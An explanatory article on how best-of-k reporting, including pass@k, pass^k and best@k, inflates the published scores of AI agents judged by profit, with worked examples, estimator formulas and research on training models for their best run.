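# Best-of-k reporting for AI agents scored by profit: what the best run per task shows and what it hides

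## Runs, tasks and the ways of counting success

In best-of-k reporting, testers let an AI agent attempt each task k times and publish only the highest result for each. The practice comes from tests of code-writing models, where an attempt either works or fails. It has since spread to tests that score an agent by the money it earns from trading on a market, running a simulated shop or looking for software flaws worth a payment. The same agent can make a large profit on one attempt and a loss on the next, so the published figure depends heavily on which attempts the testers count.

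A best-of-k figure is what a user would earn if they could always keep the best of k attempts and discard the rest. This is often possible with computer programs, because the user can test each version before relying on one. But a trader who places four losing bets before a winning one can't discard the losses, because the money is already gone.

### Agents, tasks and runs

A large language model (LLM) produces text in small pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) defines an LLM agent as a computer program that lets such a model take actions on its own to complete a task. At its simplest, the program is a loop in which the model reads the goal and the record so far, calls a tool (to send an email or search the web, for example), receives the tool's reply and repeats. Engineers call the program around the model a harness or scaffold.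 Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that a test of "an agent" tests the harness and model together, so the same model in a new harness is a new agent for testing purposes.

A task is a test item with fixed starting conditions and a fixed method of grading, and a benchmark is a collection of tasks. A run, which Anthropic calls a "trial", is one complete attempt by an agent at one task, from a fresh start. An agent that carries over notes from its last attempt is not repeating the task. For a run to count as a repeat, the testers must also keep everything else the same. In the trading experiment in *AlphaForgeBench* (2026), for example, all five runs of a model used the same prompt template, method of preparing the data and agent configuration.

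Some tasks are scored as a pass or a fail, and others by an outcome score, a numerical result such as profit in dollars. Backlund and Petersson gave their agents a simulated vending machine and $500, and scored them by net worth at the end: cash in hand, cash still in the machine, and unsold stock at its wholesale price. *Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) used a simulated export shop with $80,000 of capital and also scored agents by final net worth. In *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data* (Bencsik, Velkey and Udvarnoki, 2026), agents built models to forecast futures returns, staked a virtual $10 on them, and were scored by the change in that balance.

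Setting a threshold, such as zero profit, turns an outcome score into a pass or fail. This discards the size of gains and losses, so a gain of one dollar counts the same as a gain of a million.

### Why identical runs differ

An LLM computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software then draws one at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. Raising a setting called temperature makes less probable tokens more likely to be drawn. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, which should make the output repeatable.

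In practice, a model can answer the same request differently even at temperature 0. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes sending one request about the physicist Richard Feynman to a Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and getting 80 different answers. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 went on to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The answers differed because computers round as they add, so the order of the additions affects the last digits of a sum. A server handles many users' requests in batches, and the order of additions varies with the size of the batch, which depends on traffic. Occasionally the rounding is enough to swap two tokens of nearly equal probability. When the engineers rewrote the software so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 answers were the same.

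An agent's runs also vary because its tools and environment can respond differently or at different speeds. In customer-service tests, a second LLM often plays the customer, and its wording changes from run to run.

A small difference early in a run can change its outcome. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs of one agent, at temperature 0, on the same repair to Django, a toolkit for building websites. The first 93 tokens of the model's reasoning were identical. Then one run continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched within a single file, put its patch in the wrong place and failed. The second searched the whole directory and fixed the problem.

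In business tasks, early choices also tie up money. Pan and colleagues note that these choices change the capital, stock and opportunities available later, so small differences compound before the final score. In the vending machine task, this can lead to very different results. In its best run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then a leading model, tracked each product's sales and found that weekends were busier. In its shortest run, it mistook orders on their way for orders delivered, never managed to stock the machine, and eventually tried to close the business. Backlund and Petersson report a mean net worth of $2,217.93 over five runs and a minimum of $476.00, which is less than the agent started with.

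"One run of an agent is one sample," Bencsik and colleagues write. Runs of the same model with the same prompt differed in their input data, their forecasting methods and sometimes their interpretation of the problem.

Some of the spread between repeated attempts comes from outside the agent, though. *KiranaBench* (2026), a test in which models manage a neighbourhood shop for 30 simulated days, changes the random seed between runs. The seed affects what happens to the shop that month, so a bad result may reflect a bad month. Pan and colleagues kept the simulated world fixed over all ten runs of each model. Only their design isolates run-to-run variance, the variance of the outcome score when the same agent repeats the same task under the same settings.

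### Passing once and passing every time

Pass-or-fail tasks have three standard measures, each averaged over tasks. pass@1 is the probability that a single run succeeds, pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the probability that all k runs succeed. The three are equal when k = 1.

The gap between pass@k and pass^k widens quickly as k grows. Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of succeeding on each run of a task, independently of the other runs. The chance that eight runs all fail is 0.7^8, or about 6%, so pass@8 is 94%. The chance that all eight succeed is 0.3^8, so pass^8 is about 0.007%, or roughly once in 15,000 sets of eight.

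pass@k grew out of code generation. Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019), in *SPoC*, built a system that translated pseudocode, a line-by-line description of a program in ordinary language, into C++. Each problem had public tests, which the system could use, and hidden tests, which it could not. The system tried candidate programs on the public tests, up to a budget of B trials, and had to submit one program, which then faced both sets. The measure was called "success rate at B". With 100 trials the system solved 44.7% of problems, against about a quarter when it simply took its first translation.

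Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) gave pass@k its present form in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, and credit the idea to Kulal and colleagues. They tested OpenAI's Codex models on 164 hand-written Python problems, each with unit tests that run the program on known inputs and check its output. One version solved 37.7% of the problems with a single sample per problem, and produced at least one correct solution for 77.5% with 100 samples per problem.

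This second measure is more generous than the first. The system in *SPoC* had to settle on a program before the hidden tests, whereas pass@k credits a problem if any sample passes the very tests that grade it. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the best of k samples when an "oracle" that knows the unit tests picks the sample. Without the oracle, they submitted whichever of the 100 samples the model had rated most probable per token, and this solved 44.5% of the problems. The selector is whatever picks one run out of k, such as a test, a simulator, a model's rating or hindsight. In this experiment, most of the gain from 100 samples depended on having a very good selector.

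Customer service calls for the opposite measure, because a company cannot let an agent handle a refund eight times and keep the best conversation. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduced pass^k, the share of tasks an agent solves in all k runs, for work that needs "reliability and consistency". Its agents dealt with simulated customers of a shop and an airline. A run succeeded if it left the company's database in the one correct state and gave the customer the required information. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, solved about 61% of the shop tasks in a single run but only about 25% in all eight runs. Models have improved a great deal since. On the telecom tasks of τ-bench's successor, *Think Before You Act* (2026) reports a pass^3 of 74.6% for Claude Opus 5.5 with an ordinary harness.

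The GPT-4o figures also show why pass^k cannot be calculated from the average success rate alone. If every shop task had had a 61% chance of success, pass^8 would have been about 2%. It was far higher because the agent solved some tasks almost every time. An agent that always solves 30% of the tasks and never solves the others has a pass@8 and a pass^8 of 30%. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) treat consistency as separate from accuracy. They score each task by (2p − 1)², where p is the observed success rate, which gives 1 for a task the agent always passes or always fails and 0 for one it passes half the time. Across 15 models, they found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability, a broader measure that includes consistency.

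Nobody knows the true success rates, so testers estimate the measures from a larger number of runs. Let n be the number of runs of a task, at least as large as k, and c the number that succeed. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items out of a. Then, as Yao and colleagues set out, the unbiased estimates for one task are:

- pass@k: 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
- pass^k: C(c, k) / C(n, k)

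The fraction in the first line is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain no success. The second line gives the share that contain only successes. Chen and colleagues used 200 samples per problem to estimate pass@k for k up to 100. They warn against putting the observed success rate into 1 − (1 − p)^k, which gives too low an estimate on average.

### One agent, three tasks, five runs

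This invented example shows what changes when the result is an amount. An agent attempts three tasks five times each. The table lists its profits in dollars, from lowest to highest within each row.

| Task | Profits in five runs | Mean | Highest | Runs with a profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −40, −10, 5, 20, 150 | 25 | 150 | 3 of 5 |
| B | 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 | 10 | 12 | 5 of 5 |
| C | −60, −20, 0, 10, 30 | −8 | 30 | 2 of 5 |
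| Total | | 27 | 192 | |

The best-of-5 total, the sum of each task's highest result, is $192. The task means sum to $27, which is a better estimate of what a user would earn by running each task once. A single run of task A accounts for $150 of the $192, and task C adds $30 even though it loses money on average.

If any profit counts as a success, pass@1 is 67%. Every task had at least one profitable run, so pass@5 is 100%, but only task B was profitable in all five, so pass^5 is 33%. For k = 2, the formulas above give pass@2 = 87% and pass^2 = 47%. These percentages would be the same if the $150 were $15 or $15,000. Using the same five runs to estimate the best profit from two or three runs requires a formula that includes the dollar amounts.

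In Pan and colleagues' export-shop test, 51% of all runs lost money, and only four of the 15 models kept their starting capital in all ten runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest mean but was not one of the four.

### Three places to take a maximum

The $192 adds up the best result on each task. A report could instead give the best whole run, which is the complete pass through the benchmark with the highest total. If the agent in the example made five passes, each containing one result from every row, the pass with the $150 result would always have the highest total, because it totals at least $98 and no other pass can exceed $62. If the results are grouped into passes at random, the best pass averages $152. It reaches $192 only when all three best results land in the same pass, which has a one in 25 chance.

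One very large result dominates that example. Over many pass-or-fail tasks, good and bad luck largely cancel within a whole run, so the best run scores barely above the average one. Bjarnason and colleagues ran the coding model Devstral-2 ten times through a benchmark of 500 software repairs. It solved 63.5% of them on average and 65.0% in its best run. Its pass@5, which lets a different run count for each task, was 76.2%, even though it draws on five runs at a time instead of ten. Its pass^5 was 49.1%. A reader who sees only "best of five" cannot tell whether the score comes from the best whole run or from the best run on each task.

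Comparing agents by their best results is also unfair when one gets more runs than another, because each extra run is another chance at a high score. Backlund and Petersson had the reverse problem when they compared worst results. Their human player beat every model on that measure, but had played only once, while each model had five chances to do badly.

A maximum can also be taken over models or settings. For GPT-Neo, an older model, Chen and colleagues used the best result from three temperatures. In *KiranaBench*, Gemma 4 had the most profitable single run, at 37,226 rupees, but lost 3,730 rupees on average. Qwen3.8 had the best average, a profit of 13,683 rupees.

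These choices can be combined. Suppose developers try four prompts, run each one five times per task, and publish the best-of-5 total for the most successful prompt. They have searched through 20 runs of every task, but the result is still labeled "best of five".

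## How pass@k is extended from success to profit

Testers who score agents by profit can adapt pass@k by setting a profit threshold and counting every run that reaches it as a success. They can also keep the dollar amounts and estimate best@k, which is the highest profit among k runs, on average.

The pass@k formula needs no change if a run passes when its profit exceeds a threshold, but the result depends on the threshold. In task A of the earlier example, five runs earned −$40, −$10, $5, $20 and $150. Three made money, so pass@2 is 90% if any profit counts. Only one earned more than $100, so raising the threshold to $100 lowers pass@2 to 40%. A threshold makes sense only when a user needs a particular amount, such as enough to repay a loan, and gains little from anything above it.

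### Estimating best@k from a set of runs

Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, extend the pass@k formula to amounts. They call the result max@k.

Suppose testers have n independent runs of a task and want to estimate the expected highest profit from k runs, where k is at most n. They could find the highest profit in every possible group of k runs and average the results. Each group is a fair sample of k runs, so this average is an unbiased estimate, meaning that it would be neither too high nor too low on average if the whole experiment were repeated many times.

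The list gets long quickly, since 100 runs contain about 17 trillion groups of ten. Sorting the runs makes it unnecessary. Number the profits in ascending order, from x₁ to xₙ. Run i is the highest in a group only if the other k − 1 members all come from the i − 1 runs below it, and there are C(i − 1, k − 1) ways to choose them. Dividing by the total number of groups gives each run's weight:

best@k = Σ (i = k to n) [C(i − 1, k − 1) / C(n, k)] × xᵢ

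Task A has ten pairs of runs. The −$10 run is the higher one in one pair, the $5 run in two, the $20 run in three and the $150 run in four. So best@2 is (−10 + 10 + 60 + 600) / 10, or $66.

The sum starts at k because the lowest k − 1 runs can never be the highest in a group of k, so their weight is zero. If Task A's worst run had lost $40,000 instead of $40, best@2 would still be $66.

If every score is 0 or 1, the highest score in a group is 1 unless all k runs fail. The average of these highest scores is then the share of groups with at least one success, which is the pass@k formula given earlier.

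The expected lowest result, min@k, has a mirror formula. Run i is the lowest in a group if the other members all come from the n − i runs above it:

min@k = Σ (i = 1 to n − k + 1) [C(n − i, k − 1) / C(n, k)] × xᵢ

For scores of 0 and 1, this turns into pass^k. For task A, the two formulas give these amounts in dollars:

| k | best@k | min@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 |
| 2 | 66 | −16 |
| 3 | 96.5 | −26.5 |
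| 4 | 124 | −34 |
| 5 | 150 | −40 |

best@k also combines the pass@k figures for every possible threshold. To see this for k = 2, start at task A's lowest result, −$40, and climb through the others. Each step adds its size in dollars multiplied by pass@2, the probability that at least one of two runs reaches the top of that step.

| Step | Size | pass@2 | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| −$40 to −$10 | $30 | 100% | $30.00 |
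| −$10 to $5 | $15 | 90% | $13.50 |
| $5 to $20 | $15 | 70% | $10.50 |
| $20 to $150 | $130 | 40% | $52.00 |

The steps add up to $106, which raises the total from −$40 to $66. Almost half of that increase comes from a level that only one run reached.

### Why the single highest result is a noisy estimate

When k equals n, there is only one possible group, so the estimate of best@n is the highest result. It is still unbiased, but it depends on a single run. In general, the top run has a weight of k/n, which is 40% for best@2 in the example and 100% for best@5. If task A's best run had earned $100 instead of $150, best@2 would be $20 lower and best@5 would be $50 lower.

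Suppose task A's five results were the only ones the agent could produce, each equally likely. A new set of five runs would miss the $150 result 33% of the time (0.8^5), and in those cases its highest result would be $20 or less. The true best@5 would be about $106, but no set of five runs would have a highest result near that.

Machine learning researchers met this problem when they trained a model many times with different settings and published only the best version. *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018) objected that the best score depends on the number of experiments. Papers usually left this number out, so readers could not compare different teams' results. *Show Your Work* (2019) proposed reporting the expected best score for every number of trials, from one up to the number the researchers ran.

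Its formula was equivalent to drawing at random from the observed trials and putting each one back before the next draw. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that this gives too low an answer on average, because drawing the same trial twice wastes a chance to find a better one. For task A, the method gives $57.80 for best@2 instead of $66. For best@5 it gives the $106 calculated above, because it assumes the agent can produce only the five results already seen. Tang and colleagues recommended the unbiased formula instead. They also tested the usual error margins for the older estimate, which rely on the same kind of resampling. In a test that estimated the best of 20 trials from 50, margins that should have contained the true value 95% of the time contained it only about 70% of the time.

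In *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021) replied that an unbiased estimate can still be far off in any one experiment. In their simulations, the unbiased formula's estimates varied most from one set of trials to the next, and the 2019 formula had a smaller average squared error. They then trained two kinds of text classifier 100 times each, drew sets of 15 to 30 results, and checked how often each formula identified the better classifier. They set k equal to n, so the unbiased formula compared only the highest score from each classifier. It gave the wrong classifier the higher estimate more often than the biased formulas did.

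This is a good argument against publishing only the maximum, but a weaker one for resampling with replacement when the scores are profits. The simulated scores clustered around 0.6 and could not exceed 1. Profits have no such limit, so one large win can make the bias severe, as the gap between $106 and $150 shows. Collecting many more runs than k reduces both the bias of the older formula and the noise of the unbiased one.

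The software library scorio uses the unbiased formula and can also calculate an uncertainty interval. To calculate the interval, it requires a fixed list of possible scores and starts with one imaginary run at each score. One of its worked examples has two tasks, five runs of each, and possible scores of 0, 0.5 and 1. The formula gives a best@2 of 0.85, and the interval runs from 0.58 to 0.92. For profits, such an interval doesn't account for a win larger than the largest amount on the list.

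### Ratios, costs and ceilings

A total in dollars depends mostly on the tasks with the most money at stake. To put tasks on the same scale, testers can divide each profit by a reference profit, such as what a human expert earned, and count any result above 1 as 1. With a reference of $50, task A's results become −0.8, −0.2, 0.1, 0.4 and 1, and best@2 is 0.52.

Without a cap, best@2 would be 1.32. Testers who cap this average, instead of capping each run before averaging, would give the agent a perfect score of 1, even though four of its five runs earned less than half the reference. Some scales also count losses as zero, which barely raises best@2, to 0.54, but triples the mean from 0.1 to 0.3.

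Another variant subtracts the cost of running the agent, since more runs always look better when costs are left out. A user who wants the best of k runs pays for all k, so the net figure is best@k minus k times the cost of a run. If each run of task A costs $30, the expected net result is −$5 for one run, $6 for two, $6.50 for three, $4 for four and zero for five.

*RSPO* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) scored each answer to a mathematics problem 0 if it was wrong, and 1 minus a length penalty of up to 0.5 if it was correct. The best of k such scores includes the penalty for the winning answer only, although the user also pays for the discarded ones.

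For pass-or-fail work, *UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines net value more simply, as the success rate times the value of the job, minus the cost of the method. Its tests used 322 real jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork. Claude Sonnet 4 completed 39.8% of them on its first attempt, and 51.2% after a human expert gave feedback on the failed work and the agent tried again. If the feedback and retry cost $10 per job, they would pay for themselves only on jobs worth more than about $88.

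Some jobs need tools or permissions that the agent doesn't have, so Yi and colleagues also multiplied pass@k by a maximum attainable success rate, which they estimated at 57%. Unlike capping profits, this scales down the average over all tasks without changing the score of any run.

The ceiling is hard to justify when testers have real counts of successes. A job that the agent never completes already contributes zero to pass@k, so multiplying by 0.57 penalizes the agent twice and puts even pass@1 below the observed success rate. The estimate is also weak, because Yi and colleagues fitted three unknown numbers to three data points from one agent, then used the same ceiling for two other agents. Their k also counts retries after feedback, whereas the pass@k formula assumes independent runs. They did not test second attempts without feedback, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came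 from the feedback and how much from having another try.

### Training a model for its best run

Developers can also train a model to raise its best@k. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem and receives a score, or reward, for each. The training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Standard training aims to maximize the average reward, while training on best@k aims to maximize the expected value of the highest reward among k attempts.

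Training for average reward and training for the best of k attempts can favor different behavior. Zhang and colleagues compare two policies, or ways of choosing actions. The first has an average reward of 6, and its best of two attempts also averages 6, so it must earn the same amount every time. The second averages only 5, but its best of two averages 7.5, as it would if each attempt earned either 0 or 10 with equal probability. Standard training therefore favors the first policy, while training for the best of two attempts (best@2) favors the second.

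Walder and Karkhanis show that a larger k favors taking more risk. In their simulation, a program produces numbers scattered around a target, and training can move the target. The reward is the square of the number, but any number above 1 gets no reward. As k increases, the best target moves closer to 1. More attempts then exceed 1 and get no reward, but this barely lowers the highest reward among the k attempts as long as one of them lands just below 1.

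Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning*, analyze what an ideal agent would do with k attempts if it could remember the earlier ones. One of their examples, with dollar amounts added here, has a safe action that pays $50 with a probability of 90% and a risky one that pays $100 with a probability of 25%. The safe action is better for a single attempt, with an average of $45 against $25. If the agent has two attempts and keeps the better result, these are its prospects:

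| Plan for two attempts | Expected best result |
|---|---|
| Risky both times | $43.75 |
| Safe both times | $49.50 |
| One of each, decided in advance | $58.75 |
| Safe first, then risky only if the safe action paid | $60.75 |

Once the agent has earned $50, a failed gamble can't reduce its score. If the safe action fails, the agent has earned nothing and should play safe again. Poiani and colleagues prove that adapting can help much more than it does in this example. For large k, there are tasks where an agent that adapts earns at least about 24% more than the best agent that ignores its earlier attempts. To act optimally, the adapting agent needs to remember only its best result so far and what it has earned in the current attempt. But the formula for best@k doesn't apply to these attempts, because they aren't independent.

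They also prove that learning a nearly ideal policy for best@k can take about k times as much data as learning one for the average. A rare, large payoff can matter a great deal over k attempts, so the learner has to estimate small probabilities precisely.

The idea of training for the best of several trials predates LLMs. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) traces it to ReMax, an objective that researchers first used in a simulator they could reset after each trial. The experiments on LLMs have mostly used mathematics and programming problems, so they are only indirect evidence about agents that handle money.

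One difficulty is deciding which attempts deserve credit. The simplest method gives every attempt in a group of k the group's highest reward, so poor attempts benefit from a good one. Zhang and colleagues call this "hitchhiking". Their method credits an attempt only with how much it would raise the highest reward among k − 1 others. On mathematics problems, it beat the simple method on every benchmark, and the simple method got worse as they raised k from 2 to 8. They recommend sampling at least 2k attempts per problem, because k attempts form only one group to learn from.

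Zhang and colleagues show that when a model is trained for pass@k on pass-or-fail problems, a correct answer gets a weight of k(1 − p)^(k−1), where p is the model's current success rate on the problem. With k = 8, the weight is 5.6 for a problem the model solves 5% of the time and 0.06 for one it solves half the time. In standard training, both weights are 1. Training for pass@8 therefore gives almost no weight to problems the model still fails half the time. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) links this shift toward rarely solved problems to cases where pass@k rose and pass@1 fell.

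Walder and Karkhanis avoided that loss in their own experiment. They trained a small version of Google's Gemma-2 on 12,000 mathematics problems, with 16 attempts at each. Training with k = 8 produced at least one correct answer on more problems than standard training did. When they switched from k = 8 to k = 1 partway through, the final model did better than the standard one on pass@k for every k above 1 that they measured, and no worse on pass@1.

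Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *The Best of N Worlds*, had less success with the method of Walder and Karkhanis. They trained a Qwen model to write programs and scored each program by the share of tests it passed. The method left best@128 lower than before training on all five benchmarks. They had used each batch of attempts for several updates, but the original formula assumes that every attempt comes from the current version of the model. After they corrected for this, best@128 rose on all five benchmarks. On CodeContests, the corrected method had the highest best@128 of the five training methods they compared (0.718), but also the lowest average score for a single attempt (0.370).

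The same experiments show that rewarding only results that meet a threshold can make a model worse. Before training, the model solved 21.1% of the CodeContests problems in a single attempt. Standard training that rewarded the share of tests passed raised this to 25.7%. Rewarding only programs that passed every test lowered it to 9.2%.

Researchers also disagree on whether training for a particular k is the best way to raise pass@k for that k. Zhang and colleagues generally got the best results when they trained and tested with the same k, as did Walder and Karkhanis. But *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a method combining pass@k objectives for many values of k did better on pass@16 than Walder and Karkhanis's method, even when that method trained directly for pass@16.

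## How much taking the best run adds, and when it changes the ranking

The gap between an agent's best@k and its average result depends on how much its results vary from run to run. If an agent earns exactly $50 every time, its best@8 is also $50. If it earns $50 on average but often earns $100 more or less than that, its best@8 can be close to $200, although a user who runs it once can expect only $50.

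### The gain in standard deviations

The usual measure of spread is the standard deviation, which is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. In a normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve, about two thirds of results lie within one standard deviation of the mean. For results like these:

best@k = mean + m_k × standard deviation

m_k is the average highest value among k independent draws from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. No exact formula gives m_k for every k, so statisticians compute it numerically. Rosser's *Numerical Computation of Low Moments of Order Statistics from a Normal Population* tabulated it in 1951 for up to 20 draws, and *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists values for up to 200. The table compares m_k with the largest gain that any distribution allows, both in standard deviations.

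| k | Normal results (m_k) | Limit for independent runs | Limit for any runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.13 | 1.73 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 1.81 | 2.65 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.06 | 3.00 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 7.02 | 9.95 |

If results are normally distributed, each extra run raises the expected best result by less than the one before. The second run adds 0.56 standard deviations, the third 0.28 and the tenth 0.05.

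Real profits often don't follow a normal distribution. In task A of the earlier example, the five results have a standard deviation of about $73. The normal formula gives $66 for best@2, which matches the direct estimate. For best@5 it gives $110, well below the observed maximum of $150, because one run earned far more than the rest.

The limit for independent runs is (k − 1)/√(2k − 1) standard deviations. Gumbel (1954), in *The Maxima of the Mean Largest Value and of the Range*, and Hartley and David (1954), in *Universal Bounds for Mean Range and Extreme Observation*, derived it in back-to-back journal articles. It holds for any distribution with a finite variance, and a short argument shows why. Rank all possible results by their percentile u, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and let x(u) be the profit at percentile u. A single run is equally likely to land at any percentile. The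 best of k runs lands near percentile u with a density of k·u^(k−1), which is largest near the top. The gain is therefore

∫ (x(u) − mean) × (k·u^(k−1) − 1) du, for u from 0 to 1.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this can't exceed the standard deviation times the root mean square of the second factor. That root mean square is √(k²/(2k − 1) − 1), or (k − 1)/√(2k − 1).

The distribution that reaches the limit for k = 8 looks like a plausible trading record. With a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $100, about 74% of runs lose money, but none loses more than $55, and the largest possible gain is $387. The expected best of eight runs is $181, compared with $142 for a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation.

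### Rare wins, floors and shared luck

A distribution has heavy tails when very large results are much more common than in a bell curve. Suppose an agent earns $1,000 in one run out of 100 and nothing in the others. Its mean is $10 and its standard deviation is about $99. The normal formula gives a best@8 of $152, but the true figure is $77, because eight runs usually include no win. At k = 100 the formula is too low, giving $260 when the true figure is $634. When wins are rare, a test with few runs can understate how much a larger k will add.

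In more extreme cases the standard deviation is infinite, so the formula and its limits no longer apply. *Fighting Bandits with a New Kind of Smoothness* (2015) bounds the expected maximum for a Pareto distribution, in which the chance of a result above a large amount x shrinks roughly as 1/x^α. The bound grows in proportion to k^(1/α), so with α = 1.5, ten times as many runs make it 4.6 times as large. For normally distributed results, going from 10 runs to 100 raises m_k by only 63%.

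On some tasks, an agent can't score below zero. An agent looking for software flaws, for example, earns either a reward or nothing, ignoring the cost of running it. Papadatos (2018), in *Optimal moment inequalities for order statistics from nonnegative random variables*, shows that in such cases the expected best of k runs is always less than k times the mean. It comes close to that limit when wins are rare. In the example above, best@8 is $77 and eight times the mean is $80.

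When results can't fall below zero, the best of k runs earns, on average, at most k times the mean of a single run. So if a run costs more than it earns on average, running the agent k times and keeping only the best result also loses money on average.

Taking the best run adds less when luck affects all the runs alike. If eight runs trade in the same market over the same month, a good month helps all of them, so it doesn't widen the best run's lead over the average. If results are normally distributed and a share r of their variance is common to all runs, the gain is multiplied by √(1 − r). With half the variance in common, the best of eight gains $101 instead of $142. In *KiranaBench*, the simulated month differs between runs, so the highest result partly reflects a lucky month, which a shopkeeper can't choose.

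Taking the best run adds the most when runs offset one another. *Tight Bounds On Expected Order Statistics* (Bertsimas, Natarajan and Teo, 2004) shows that the expected best of k runs is at most √(k − 1) standard deviations above the mean, whether or not the runs are independent, and gives a case that reaches this limit. Suppose eight runs each back a different horse in a race between eight evenly matched horses. The winning run gains $265 and the other seven lose $38 each. Together they break even, and each run has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $100, but the best of the eight earns $265 every time. An agent that bets on a price rise in some runs and a fall in others benefits in the same way.

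### Twenty tasks without any skill

Suppose a benchmark has 20 trading tasks, and an agent with no skill attempts each one eight times. The profit from each run is independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $100.

The expected best result on each task is 1.42 × $100, or about $142. The expected best-of-8 total is 20 times that, or about $2,850.

Now suppose the testers group the runs into eight complete passes through the benchmark and report the pass with the highest total profit. Within each pass, gains on some tasks cancel losses on others before the testers choose a pass. The variances of independent results add up, so the standard deviation of a pass's total is √20 × $100, or $447. The best of eight totals averages 1.42 × $447, or about $640, although the expected profit from using this agent once on all 20 tasks is zero.

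With N tasks like these, taking the best of k runs on each task inflates the total by N × m_k standard deviations, while taking the best whole run inflates it by √N × m_k. The first inflation is √N times the second, or 4.5 times as large for 20 tasks and 22 times for 500.

| Tasks | Best-of-8 total | Per task | Best whole run of eight | Per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $712 | $142 | $318 | $64 |
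| 20 | $2,847 | $142 | $637 | $32 |
| 80 | $11,389 | $142 | $1,273 | $16 |
| 500 | $71,180 | $142 | $3,183 | $6 |

Testers usually add tasks to make a result more reliable, because random errors cancel in an average. This works for the best whole run, whose inflation per task shrinks toward zero as tasks are added. It doesn't work for the best-of-8 total, because testers discard the seven lower results on each task before summing. That removes the unlucky results that would offset the lucky ones, so every task adds the same $142 of inflation.

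The two figures are closer if one task varies far more than the others, because that task then dominates both. They are also closer if luck carries over between tasks, for example if an agent is bold throughout one pass and cautious throughout the next.

The error bar makes the inflated total look reliable. The highest of eight normal results varies less than a single result does, with a standard deviation of $61 instead of $100. Over 20 tasks, the best-of-8 total has a standard deviation of about $273. A report could then give the agent's score as $2,850 plus or minus $270, which is more than ten standard deviations above zero. With 80 tasks, the score would be about 21 standard deviations above zero. These error bars correctly describe how much the total would change if the testers repeated the whole exercise, but they don't measure whether the agent makes money in an ordinary run.

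For agents with rare wins, the maximum can vary more than a single run. Papadatos proved in *Maximum Variance of Order Statistics* that the maximum reaches its largest possible variance only when outcomes have two possible values. The agent that earns $1,000 once in 100 runs has such outcomes, and its standard deviation is $99 for a single run and $267 for the best of eight.

### How a riskier agent takes the lead

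A hypothetical competitor to the unskilled agent earns $50 per task on average, with a standard deviation of $20. It almost never loses money and makes $1,000 on an average pass through the 20 tasks. Its expected best-of-8 total is $1,569, slightly more than half the unskilled agent's $2,847.

Whether a ranking changes depends on k. Let agent A have a mean profit of $2,000 and a standard deviation of $1,000, while agent B has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $3,000. With normal results, their best@k figures in thousands of dollars are:

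| k | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 2.56 | 1.69 |
| 3 | 2.85 | 2.54 |
| 4 | 3.03 | 3.09 |
| 8 | 3.42 | 4.27 |
| 10 | 3.54 | 4.62 |

A leads up to k = 3, and B leads from k = 4. The lead changes when m_k exceeds the difference between the means divided by the difference between the standard deviations. That ratio is 2/2 = 1 here, and m_k first exceeds 1 at k = 4. If A's mean were $3,000, the ratio would be 1.5, and B would not take the lead until k = 10.

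B loses money in half its runs, while A does so in about 2% of its runs. If both agents run once, A earns more about 74% of the time. On average, the worst of four runs is a profit of $970 for A and a loss of $3,090 for B. The ranking at k = 4 is still correct for a user who can keep the best of four runs and discard the others at no cost, but for anyone else it rewards B for taking risks.

Rankings based on pass-or-fail scores can reverse in the same way. Suppose one agent always solves the same half of the tasks and never solves the rest, so its pass@k is 50% for every k. Another has a 5% chance of solving each task on each attempt. Its pass@1 is only 5%, but its pass@k is higher than the first agent's from k = 14 onward and reaches 99.4% at k = 100.

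*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) explains this through a curve called Cover@τ, the share of tasks on which an agent's success rate is at least τ. The average height of the curve over all values of τ is pass@1. The pass@k score is a weighted average of the same curve, with weight k(1 − τ)^(k−1) at each τ, which favors low success rates more as k grows. At k = 8, half of the weight falls on success rates below 8.3%. As k grows without limit, pass@k becomes the share of tasks that the agent has any chance of solving.

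### Comparing agents with different numbers of runs

*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that extra runs never lower an agent's expected best result. They can raise it substantially. Over the 20 tasks, the unskilled agent's best runs have an expected total of $1,693 with three runs per task and $3,078 with ten, so the extra runs alone add $1,385.

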